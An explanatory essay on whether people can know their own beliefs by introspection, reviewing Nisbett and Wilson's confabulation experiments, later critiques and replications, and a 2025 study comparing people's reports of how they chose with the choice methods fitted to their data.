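# Can We Know Our Own Beliefs by Introspection When Belief-Formation Is Largely Unconscious?

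## What the question asks, and three arguments for doubt

In philosophy, self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, desires, intentions and beliefs. Most philosophers since Descartes have thought that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world and of other people's minds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), but they disagree about what the difference is. Belief is a hard case because people routinely say what they believe without seeming to check anything, yet much of what produces their beliefs is unconscious. The question is whether someone who does not know how she came to believe something can still know that she believes it, and if so, how.

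Suppose a manager interviews a candidate and comes to believe that he would be weak in the job. When a colleague asks why, she says his answers about budgets lacked detail, but they were at least as detailed as those of the person she later hires. She formed the belief because he looks and talks like someone she once had to dismiss, a resemblance she hasn't noticed. She is sincere but wrong about why she holds the belief, though she still seems to know what she believes.

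### What there is to know

The manager could be right or wrong about at least five things. The first is the content of her belief, that the candidate would be weak. The second is her attitude to that content. She might only suspect, or fear, or (if a friend of hers also wants the job) hope that he would be weak, and the same words running through her head could express any of these. The third is how strong the belief is, which she may have no idea of until someone offers her a bet. The fourth is what caused the belief, and the fifth is what she believed earlier, such as last week when she first read his application.

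Knowing that one has a belief also does not require the belief to be true or justified. Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), borrows a case from the philosopher André Gallois in which a man believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger because his fortune-teller says so. The belief is false and unjustified, but he can still know that he holds it. The case is only a limited guide to the manager's, since the man presumably knows where his belief came from and she does not.

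The manager still believes the candidate is weak when she is asleep or thinking about lunch. This is a standing belief, which many philosophers understand as a set of dispositions to think, act and feel. On this view, her belief consists at least partly in her readiness to pass over his name and to expect trouble if someone else hires him. A judgement is an event, such as the moment on the way back to her desk when she consciously takes it to be true that he is not up to the job. Judgements often start or express standing beliefs, but a person can make a judgement without having the matching belief. The manager might reread her notes, sincerely judge that he is as good as anyone, and go on treating him as a risk. When she says or thinks "I believe he would be weak", she makes a self-ascription, which is true if she has the belief, whatever the candidate is actually like.

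Introspection is whatever first-personal way the manager has of learning about her own current mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that nearly all philosophers accept: introspection yields judgements about a mind rather than the outside world, only about one's own mind, and only about what is going on now or very close to now. The manager can remember what she thought last week and introspect that memory, but the time limit means she cannot introspect last week's belief. Philosophers disagree about whether introspection must also be direct, detect a state that was already there, and take some effort. Silins, in *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, requires only that a person form the judgement in a way nobody else could use on her mind, and he allows that the judgement might still rest on an inference.

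Self-knowledge is inferential if a person reaches it by reasoning from evidence or other premises, just as someone who sees a wet pavement concludes that it rained in the night. Otherwise it is direct. Cassam, who argues in *Self-Knowledge and Inference* that people know their attitudes mainly by inference, stresses that these inferences are often automatic and barely conscious. He also distinguishes two senses of "inferential". In the psychological sense, a process of inference, conscious or not, produces the self-ascription. In the other sense, the self-ascription is justified partly by the person's justification for believing other things. In either sense, the manager's knowledge of what she thinks of the candidate may be inferential even if she has no impression of having worked it out.

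### Security and method

Byrne distinguishes two claims about self-knowledge that are often made together. The claim of "privileged" access is that a person's beliefs about her own mind are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about anyone else's. The claim of "peculiar" access is that she has a method of knowing her own mind that only she can use. Byrne observes that neither claim entails the other, although he expects the method to explain why self-knowledge is especially secure.

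Crispin Wright's example of a kaleidoscope, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection develops, shows how a person could have the method without the security. Only the person holding the kaleidoscope sees the tumbling shapes, but she may be colour-blind and not know it, and people familiar with the design may know the pattern's symmetry better than she does. (Wright himself meant the kaleidoscope as a contrast with self-knowledge.) Gilbert Ryle's view, from 1949, is close to the reverse. He thought that people know themselves at most somewhat better than they know others, because they are always present to observe their own behaviour, which would give them a little extra security with no special method.

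Many philosophers use "privileged access" for both claims. In a narrower sense that separates them, a person has privileged access to a state if she has a way of knowing it that an equally informed outsider lacks. The words "equally informed" exclude the kind of advantage Ryle describes. If an assistant who had all of the manager's evidence could say what the manager believes as well as the manager can, then the manager's only advantage is that she has seen more.

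Neither claim requires infallibility. A person is infallible about her mental states if she cannot believe that she is in one without being in it. Descartes thought that people could be infallible about their own sensations and emotions if they took great care, and many later philosophers agreed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* reports that philosophers and psychologists now reject the thesis almost uniformly. The easiest counterexamples involve other people's testimony. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge, Kate trusts her therapist, so she believes him when he wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate then has a false belief about her own attitude, and she also fails to recognise that she trusts her mother.

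A defender can reply that the thesis concerns only introspection, and Kate did not introspect. Critics therefore look for cases in which introspection itself goes wrong. In an example from Rogers Albritton, members of a fraternity show a new student a razor, blindfold him, and tell him that they will draw it across his throat. He feels something and for a split second believes that he is in pain. Then he decides that the sensation is one of cold, and when the blindfold comes off he sees that he was touched with an icicle. Silins considers the reply that the student's belief that he was in pain was not introspective either, because it relied on what he had heard about the razor. But suppose the student has taken a course in the philosophy of mind, and judges by introspection that he is introspecting a pain. If the first belief was not introspective, he still has a false introspective belief,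 now about whether he is introspecting.

A more general reason for giving up infallibility is that if a state and a person's belief about it are distinct and causally linked, a stroke or a neurosurgeon could break the link. Philosophers who still defend infallibility mostly confine it to small classes of thoughts, such as the thought that one is thinking of a pink elephant. That thought contains a thought of a pink elephant, so nobody can have it falsely. Hardly anyone, then, holds a view that a single false self-report would refute. A serious argument for doubt has to show either that people do not know their beliefs in ordinary cases or that they know them in no special way.

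### What "unconscious" covers

Several kinds of processes and influences shape our beliefs unconsciously. Some are processes that nobody expects to observe in herself, such as the early stages of vision or the sorting of speech into phonemes. Others are influences that a person might have noticed but did not, like the resemblance in the manager's case. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made these influences famous in 1977. Motives can also shape beliefs unconsciously. Someone may come to think a dull task pleasant because this makes her feel less foolish for having praised it. Presumably, the change would bring her no relief if she could see it happening.

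People can readily avow a belief that an unconscious process produced, as the manager does. Many philosophers also accept that some beliefs are themselves hidden from the believer, in roughly Freud's sense, but that claim needs separate evidence. Some belief-formation is conscious. Silins points out that someone who consciously reasons her way to a conclusion, and knows that she is doing so, seems to know by introspection how she got there.

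### Argument A: hidden causes

The simplest argument for doubt goes from hidden causes to hidden beliefs.

- A1. The processes that form a person's beliefs are largely hidden from her.
- A2. A person cannot know a belief of hers without knowing what formed it.
- A3. So, for the most part, people do not know their own beliefs.

This conclusion is drastic because it implies that the manager does not know her belief at all, even indirectly. A1 has wide support. Keeling, in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018), notes that even those who think people have privileged access to some mental facts doubt that these include the causes of their attitudes. So the argument depends on A2. This premise is easy to assume without stating, because it is easy to move from "she doesn't know why she thinks that" to "she doesn't know her own mind". Nisbett and Wilson did not make this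 move. They held that people could know the attitudes themselves with "near certainty".

Still, one might accept A2 for two reasons. First, an attitude's basis may be part of what makes it the attitude it is. If the manager's view of the candidate comes entirely from his likeness to someone else, perhaps it is not a belief about his competence, only a dislike that she expresses as a judgment about competence. Second, knowing a belief may require being able to answer for it, which she cannot do if the reasons she would offer are not her actual reasons.

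A2 is easy to confuse with the more common view that what makes a state a belief is how it disposes a person to think, act and feel. A2 is about where the belief came from, which someone could be badly placed to know even if they were well placed to know its effects.

### Argument B: standing beliefs are not conscious

The dispositions raise a difficulty of their own.

- B1. A standing belief is a lasting state, made up at least partly of dispositions, and is not itself a conscious event.
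- B2. A person can know directly only what is conscious in her at the time.
- B3. So nobody knows her standing beliefs directly.
- B4. So if she knows them at all, she infers them, from such things as her judgements, inner speech, feelings and behaviour.

To know that she believes the candidate is weak, the manager would have to know how she is inclined to reason, act and feel about him, and she cannot observe these inclinations directly. Her evidence is a thought that crosses her mind, a sinking feeling when his name comes up, and perhaps the fact that she left him off a list. From these she infers, probably very fast, that she believes he is weak. The argument does not depend on the belief having bad or hidden causes, so it would apply just as well to a belief she had consciously reasoned her way to.

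Philosophers often reach the same conclusion through a trilemma that Paul Boghossian set out in 1989. A person must know her attitudes by inner observation, by inference, or on the basis of nothing. Observation seems unable to reveal a state partly defined by its relations to other things, just as you can't tell that a man is an uncle by looking at him. Knowing them on the basis of nothing seems wrong too. People can attend more or less closely to their thoughts, some adults report them better than others, and everybody makes mistakes, which suggests that self-knowledge is an achievement. Boghossian thought that inference would not give truly privileged access either and left the puzzle unsolved, whereas Cassam holds that we know our attitudes by inference.

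B's conclusion is milder than A's, since inferential knowledge is still knowledge, but it raises doubt about how special self-knowledge is. If the manager infers her belief, she is doing roughly what her assistant does, with some extra evidence, and she can make the same sorts of mistake. Cassam accepts this and holds that knowing oneself differs from knowing others mainly in the kinds of evidence available.

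B2 is more open to dispute than B1, which is close to a definition. Some philosophers hold that a conscious judgement can by itself justify ascribing the standing belief to oneself, without inference. Others hold that the mind has a mechanism for monitoring its own beliefs. Both groups have to reject B2.

### Argument C: false reports feel like true ones

The obvious objection to B is that knowing what one believes does not feel like inferring anything. Argument C, a reply to this objection, starts from confabulation, which is giving an invented account of one's own attitudes or reasons without realizing it is invented.

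- C1. People sometimes confabulate.
- C2. To the person who gives it, a confabulated report seems just like the reports that people usually credit to direct knowledge.
- C3. So people can have the feeling of knowing directly when they do not know directly.
- C4. So the feeling is no evidence that they ever do.

The argument comes mainly from Peter Carruthers. Fiala and Nichols reconstruct it in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection* (2009) in order to attack it. People identify their own current states quickly, accurately and confidently, while their judgements about other minds seem slower and less sure. That contrast seems to be evidence that people have a special way of knowing their own minds, but it is no longer evidence if confabulated reports come just as easily and confidently. Carruthers adds that there is no other good reason to believe people have a special way of knowing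 their own attitudes, and concludes that they always interpret themselves, whether they are right or wrong.

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, proposes that interpreting our own minds feels direct because the faculty people use for reading minds contains two rules: if someone thinks that she is in a mental state, she is in it, and if she thinks that she is not, she is not. When another person's words are ambiguous or possibly deceitful, people slow down and notice themselves interpreting. With their own words, the two rules stop this inquiry early, so they accept the first interpretation and it does not seem like one. Carruthers grants that self-reports are generally reliable, but in his view this does not show how people arrive at them.

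This argument depends on C2, which gets some support from experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues. They asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly handed them the photograph of the other one, and asked for their reasons. Many missed the switch and explained a choice they had not made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, these explanations did not differ systematically from explanations of real choices in hesitation, emotion, detail or length. But this compares what people said and how they said it, not what it was like for them to say it, and it concerns reasons for choices rather than beliefs. Fiala and Nichols also object to C2, writing that nobody had ever asked the participants in confabulation studies whether they took themselves to be introspecting or interpreting.

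A stronger version of C concludes that a person who cannot tell her inventions from her accurate reports should not trust any of them. This requires a further premise, that nobody can know something through a report she could not tell apart from a false one. Without that premise, C is about how people know their minds, not whether they do. Silins distinguishes the reliability *of* introspection, which is how often introspective judgements are true, from reliability *about* introspection, which is how often people are right that they are introspecting. The manager could be wrong to think that she finds her opinion of the candidate by looking directly inward, and still be right about what the opinion is.

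## The evidence that people misreport the causes of their judgements

Premise A1 of Argument A, that the processes behind a person's beliefs are largely hidden from her, owes much of its standing in psychology to one review article, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Several psychologists had already written that people are conscious of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. For example, a man asked for his mother's maiden name recalls it at once, but if asked how he found it, he can only say that it just came to him. Nisbett and Wilson agreed, but began by pointing out that these psychologists were extrapolating from perception and memory, and had no data on choosing, evaluating or solving problems. The earlier work also couldn't explain why the same man answers fluently when asked why he took his job.

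### Stockings, cords, word pairs and a lecturer

In the best-known experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the exact split from Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 report: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people chose each pair, from left to right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The same thing happened with 378 people and four different nightgowns. The researchers found the effect by accident, after trying without success to manipulate the smell of the garments.

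They also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a room strewn with poles, clamps and pliers, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to find another. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other. Most people could not find it unaided. After several minutes Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

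When Maier asked people how they got the idea, they told him that it had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left. A professor of psychology described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint. But Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped. So Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even the people who gave the right answer had observed the hint's effect on their thinking.

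In the word-pair study, 81 students memorised a list of pairs and then did a word-association task. One pair was "ocean–moon", and the students were later asked to name a detergent. Memorising the eight pairs meant to prompt particular answers, such as "Tide", raised the average frequency of those answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned one when explaining an answer. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mothers use it, or that they like the box.

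These explanations aren't obviously wrong, though. Suppose that 40 people have learned "ocean–moon" and eight of them say "Tide". About four would have said it anyway, and we can't tell from the data which four. A student whose mother uses Tide may well be one of them. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the things they manipulated may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient, in which case participants could be right that something else mattered more. Direct questioning provides better evidence of error. When asked, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, the researchers divided the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than were estimated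 to have been influenced.

It is harder to explain away the study of liking for a lecturer. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian teacher who spoke English with a pronounced accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic. In the other he was cold, and said that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students liked the warm version much better (averages of 5.48 and 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most who saw it found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and about half liked his accent, whereas most who saw the cold version found all three irritating. Perhaps he had simply smiled more when he was playing warm. To check, the researchers played the tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions.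 (Silent tapes could not, of course, settle anything about the accent.)

The researchers then asked 34 of the original students whether their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings, and most said no. They asked another 56 the reverse, whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. On balance, those who had seen the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, which seems to be the reverse of what happened. Nisbett and Wilson allow that all three traits may have been unattractive to begin with. In that case these students were partly right, but the students who saw the warm version were wrong to think that the same traits had not affected them.

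People also named causes that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib did not detectably change the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description thought it had added to the impact. Students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had not. But most correctly said that a badly focused projector had made no difference.

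Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. The error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often people misreport causes in ordinary life. They add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports, since most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect.

### Where the explanations come from

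If people cannot observe what influenced them, their fluent answers must have another source. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people judge how plausible it is that a given kind of cause would produce a given kind of response. Take a man who says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, found an obvious answer, and quickly checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there, without examining his own enjoyment. People may base such judgements on explicit rules, such as that drivers stop because the light changes, on unspoken cultural assumptions, or on generalisations from experience. In unfamiliar cases, they may rely on a similarity in meaning between the cause and the effect.

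Such theories are often true. If a stranger hits someone, the victim will dislike the stranger and correctly explain why. On this account, the victim is right because the blow is a memorable and plausible cause with no plausible rival, and he could have explained another victim's dislike just as well. Clinicians and stockbrokers have some idea of how they weigh pieces of information, but they learned what weights to use in their training.

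The account predicts that outsiders who know only the outline of the situation will give the same explanations as participants, including the wrong ones. Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis-centre counsellor. Each of four facts appeared in some files but not others: she was attractive, she had superb academic credentials, she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and she had been in a serious car accident. Some of the women also expected to meet her. The women rated her in four respects and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers, who saw no file, answered general questions, such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

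| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Participants accurately reported what influenced their judgements only for intelligence, where the culture has clear ideas about what ought to count. Observers' predictions for intelligence were just as good (.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description.

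These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares averages for only five facts, and with so few points, a correlation of .14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.85 to .91. Averaging can also hide accurate individual reports. If the spilled coffee put one woman off and charmed another, and both reported this correctly, the opposite effects would cancel out in the averages. In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Smith and Miller objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from the job-applicant study, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes.

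When observers are almost perfectly right, as they were about the intelligence ratings, participants can't do noticeably better whatever method they use, so a tie doesn't show that both groups used the same method. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that treating agreement with observers as evidence that participants lack access to their cognitive processes confounds the test. They also think that the original data don't hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter wants to hear.

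Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that nothing could falsify, since a wrong report counts against introspection and a right one counts as a lucky use of a theory. The comparison with observers partly answers this complaint, because participants could turn out to be more accurate than observers, which would count against Nisbett and Wilson. According to Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, this has happened. The later studies they cite as evidence include one from 1989 by the psychologist Peter White, who in 1980 had published what he called a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson. If Newell and Shanks are right, Nisbett and Wilson were wrong to claim that people are in general no better than observers at explaining their own responses, even if people do often fall back on plausible theories.

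### Remote causes and immediate ones

The position of a pair of stockings affected whether people chose it, but it may not have been the basis for their choice. Newell and Shanks, developing an argument of Smith and Miller's, suppose that people looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. When the pairs are identical, this rule leads them to choose the one on the far right. Someone who followed it would be correct to say that she chose on quality and to deny that she chose on position, because position only determined the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. The day of the week made a difference, but it would be odd to call it an unconscious influence on her choice. The interviewers could have established an unconscious influence only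 if people had denied comparing the pairs one after another, but the interviewers never asked them whether they had done so.

This reconstruction is reasonable, and Nisbett and Wilson wondered whether people were carrying over a habit of shopping around. But only 40% chose the rightmost pair, and everyone would have done so if they had all followed the rule strictly. Even if the reconstruction is right, people were still partly mistaken. A person who praised the knit of her chosen pair may have been right that she had been judging knit, but the pair was no better knitted than the others.

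The manager's belief about the candidate may have formed in a similar way. Perhaps his resemblance to the person she dismissed made his answers about budgets sound thin, and this made her think he would be weak. Her explanation would then include a real cause of her belief but leave out the resemblance that affected how she heard his answers.

This defence is weaker against the lecturer study. The students' liking for the teacher, unlike the order of garments on a table, was a current state of their own. The researchers asked about it directly, and most students still denied that it had influenced them.

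*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-reading of the stocking study, questions whether the study tested introspection at all. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and have mistaken reasoning and retrospection for introspection. Someone who explains her choice afterwards relies on memory and reasoning, and she could do both badly without having introspected badly. This defends introspection by narrowing what people can expect from it, so that they can no longer expect it to tell them why they chose as they did.

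Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offer a more practical way to separate accurate reports from inaccurate ones. In their model, people can report what they attended to, because attention puts it in short-term memory. People who think aloud report this information while it is still there, whereas later reports depend on what they have retained. People asked about something they never attended to have nothing to remember and must infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think this explains the inaccurate reports in other research, since experimenters often ask about motives and reasons that participants never attended to.

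Their model also suggests how to tell remembering from guessing. Someone who says that she solved a problem by breaking it into subgoals could be repeating a theory of how people solve problems. If she immediately names particular subgoals, and these fit the other evidence about how she reached the solution, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers them. By this standard, Maier's professor may have accurately reported imagining monkeys, even if, as Nisbett and Wilson insist, imagining them did not solve the problem. Ericsson and Simon do not dispute that people who explained their motives afterwards did no better than observers, but they object to dismissing all verbal reports for that reason.

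Newell and Shanks set similar standards. To test awareness fairly, researchers should ask about information that bears on the decision, ask as soon as possible, and give people the same cues they had when they decided. The answers should not be affected by factors such as a wish to look sensible. After reviewing several areas of research on decisions, Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences, but this conclusion depends on what counts as one. Suppose your mother told you as a child that spinach is good for you, and you have forgotten her advice but now order spinach because you believe it is healthy. They do not count her advice as an unconscious influence on the order. This seems fair for the question of how people know their decisions, but A1 is about what forms beliefs, and her advice helped form your belief that spinach is healthy.

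### Repeating the experiments

Later researchers have found position effects, though not always the same one. According to Nakajima and colleagues, Nicholas Christenfeld found that when Californian supermarkets stocked four rows of the same product on a shelf, shoppers took 71% of items from the middle two. Nakajima and colleagues found a bias to the right in Japan. Diners in a university cafeteria chose from three bins of identical chopsticks, and on average took about 66 pairs from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right. Supermarket shoppers also favoured the right, but less strongly.

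The researchers suspect that people reach for whatever is nearest the hand they use. In an earlier experiment in a mock shop, Nakajima and others put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, which led people to pick up goods with the other hand. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those who used the left took 63% from the leftmost. So the effect does occur in some settings, but its causes may differ between them. The two Japanese field studies only counted what people took, so they give no new evidence of misreporting.

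In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found a bias towards the rightmost of several equally valued objects only in one specific spatial arrangement. People could also predict the bias correctly if they had enough help imagining the situation. This counts against the idea that people will always find position too implausible to name as a cause.

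Beauvois and Cambon (1997) replicated the job-applicant study more closely in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*. They gave 96 business students a similar file and varied the academic record, the spilled coffee and the car accident. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant, and these students' reports of what had influenced them were only weakly related to the real effects (r = .25, not statistically significant), much as Nisbett and Bellows had found. They told the other half to memorise as many details as they could, and these students' reports matched the real effects almost perfectly (r = .97).

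Beauvois and Cambon doubt that memorising gave people insight into their own reasoning. Both groups made much the same claims about what had influenced them (r = .85), and the claims of the students who were forming an impression also matched the real effects in the memorising group (r = .85). All the students seem to have had the same theories about what matters in an applicant. Those who memorised the file had drawn few conclusions as they read, so they applied these theories when they had to judge her, which made their reports accurate.

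Beauvois and Cambon suggest that the impression group made errors because a reader draws an interim conclusion from each fact, then remembers the conclusion and forgets the fact. By the end she has an opinion of the applicant but no memory of how she formed it. This is only a conjecture about their students, but it describes how someone could keep a belief but forget its origins.

### What is left of Argument A

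Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows her own history, what she is attending to and what she is now feeling, and that she knows her emotions, evaluations and plans at least better than observers do. They think this access is partly why people also credit themselves with access to their mental processes. They find it puzzling, though, that people so easily confuse these private facts with processes to which they may have no access at all. Reyes and Sackur (2018) similarly take the theory to be that people can sometimes introspect their cognitive states but generally not the processes that lead to them.

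The distinction between a process and its products, such as a belief, a preference or a mental image, isn't always sharp. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson's, after recalling his mother's maiden name, said he knew exactly how he had done it. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They reply that the uncle's name was an intermediate result, and that the man still couldn't say how he had retrieved it. That is true, but one could say the same about any reported step. If a step counts as a product as soon as a person can report it, then nobody can report a process. Smith and Miller reasonably complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report.

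Despite this difficulty, the experiments support A1 within limits. People questioned moments after making a judgement can miss real influences on it and name imaginary ones. Nisbett and Wilson say this does not rule out accurate reports under other conditions, such as after coaching or when someone interrupts the process midway. In *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson (2002) conceded that the original argument fails for responses caused by conscious thought. For example, a woman who turns down a flat because she has just worked out that she can't afford it may know why she did so.

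None of this supports A2, the premise that a person can't know a belief without knowing what formed it. Most of the experiments rely on people knowing their attitudes reasonably well. The halo effect, for example, is a difference between what two groups of students said about their own likes and dislikes. If the researchers could have learned nothing from these reports about what the students liked, there would have been no halo effect to explain. So anyone who cites the study to show that people don't know their attitudes is already assuming that the students knew theirs.

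Some of the older research in the review does concern products. In one experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues, people agreed to a second series of electric shocks after being offered either a good reason or a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned faster during the shocks and had a weaker skin response, supposedly because they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson found that most studies of this type showed a change in behaviour or physiology but no significant change in what people said about their evaluations or motives. They infer that people sometimes could not report the new evaluation. But perhaps there was no new evaluation, and the theory that predicted one was wrong. Smith and Miller suspected that the article served to protect such theories from this awkward result. Even if Nisbett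 and Wilson are right, the experiment gives no reason to think that people missed the evaluation *because* they didn't know its cause.

In another of these studies, by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high-school students discussed busing pupils to racially integrate schools. A confederate of the researchers used persuasive arguments to turn most of the students who had favoured busing against it. Afterwards these students could state their new opinion, but they remembered having always opposed busing, even though they knew that the researchers had their earlier answers and would check. They misremembered their earlier opinion and did not notice that it had changed, but nothing in the result suggests that they were wrong about their current one.

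A defender of A2 therefore needs an argument about what beliefs are, perhaps that the manager merely dislikes the candidate. The lecturer study gives this suggestion some appeal, since students who called the teacher's accent irritating may only have been expressing dislike of him. But an unacknowledged dislike can make an accent irritating to listen to. A student who reports that it irritates her is then right about that, even if she is wrong about why.

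## The evidence that people can report how they chose

Nisbett and Wilson could show that people as a group were wrong about what had influenced them, but they could seldom check any one person's report. They could not tell, for instance, which students said "Tide" because they had memorised "ocean–moon". In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) estimated what had influenced each person and compared this with that person's own report. Across five studies with 1,144 Americans, they found that people often know a good deal about how they chose.

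### How the task works

In two of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two imaginary rental homes. A table showed how the homes compared on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, people chose between real films that differed in attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and at the end they had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. The researchers made everyone wait seven seconds before each choice to discourage careless clicking. They also told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

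The researchers then worked out how each person had chosen, using only the choices. On the textbook account, a person gives each attribute a weight for how much it matters to her, multiplies each of a home's scores by the matching weight, and adds up the results:

value of a home = (weight₁ × score₁) + … + (weight₉ × score₉)

Ana is more likely to choose a home the more its value exceeds the other's. Suppose she gives size a weight of 0.8, the kitchen 0.4 and everything else 0. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.9 and 0.1. A is then worth 0.80 and B 0.76, so she slightly prefers A.

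Many people take shortcuts, though. Some decide based on a single attribute, and some treat every attribute they care about as equally important. Others notice only which home is better on an attribute, not by how much. If Ana did this, B would get 0.8 for being bigger and A would get 0.4 for its better kitchen, so she would prefer B even though her weights had not changed.

People can combine some of these shortcuts, so there are six possible methods, including the full weighted sum. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person's choices to estimate the probability that the person had used each method and the weights that best explained those choices. They also tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods and weights they had set. They identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of these choosers and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

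Finally, people reported how they thought they had chosen. They rated how much they had cared about each attribute and how well a description of each shortcut fitted what they had done. The researchers randomised the order of these two tasks.

### How accurate the reports were

For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. The average was 0.80 in the first housing study, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the film study. A correlation only measures whether the two sets of weights rise and fall together. If Ana reported 0.4 for size and 0.2 for the kitchen, exactly half her real weights, her correlation would still be 1. So the researchers also measured the average distance between reported and fitted weights, which was 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

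These results were better than specialists expected. The researchers described the housing task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32.

People were less accurate about their method. In the housing studies 35% and 36% named the fully correct one, as did 47% in the film study, whereas random guessing would be right one time in six. Here the specialists' average prediction, 36%, was right. But about 40% of participants used the full weighted sum, so anyone who gave that answer for everybody would have been right about as often as the participants were about themselves. Better evidence that people knew their method is that those who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who had not.

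### Why the researchers paid observers

An accurate report need not come from introspection. After 100 choices, Ana might remember that she kept picking the bigger home and conclude that size matters to her. A friend looking over her shoulder could have concluded the same. Or she might assume that she cares about size because she knows most people do. Nisbett and Wilson tested for this by checking whether participants were more accurate than outside observers. But their observers had only a general description of the situation, so a participant could do better without introspecting, just by having watched herself choose.

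Morris and colleagues therefore gave their observers much more information. They paired each observer with an earlier participant, the "decider", and showed the observer the same pairs of options. After seven seconds, the observer learned which option the decider had picked and had to click on it before moving on. The observer then answered the same questions as the decider, but about the decider. Observers knew from the beginning what they would have to report, and the researchers paid them a bonus for accuracy. The deciders had neither the warning nor the bonus, so if they still did better, the observers' lack of effort would be an unlikely explanation.

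An invented example with three attributes shows how the comparison works.

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Decider's report | Observer's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Traffic | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with fitted weights | | about 0.98 | about 0.24 |

The decider is slightly wrong about how much each attribute matters to her, but she ranks them correctly and gets the differences between them roughly right. The observer has noticed that she likes big homes with good kitchens, but he wrongly thinks that the kitchen matters most and that traffic matters nearly as much as size.

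The real gap was smaller than this. For homes, the observers' average correlation was about 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the deciders. For films, it was about 0.32, compared with 0.57. Deciders were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the correct method, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

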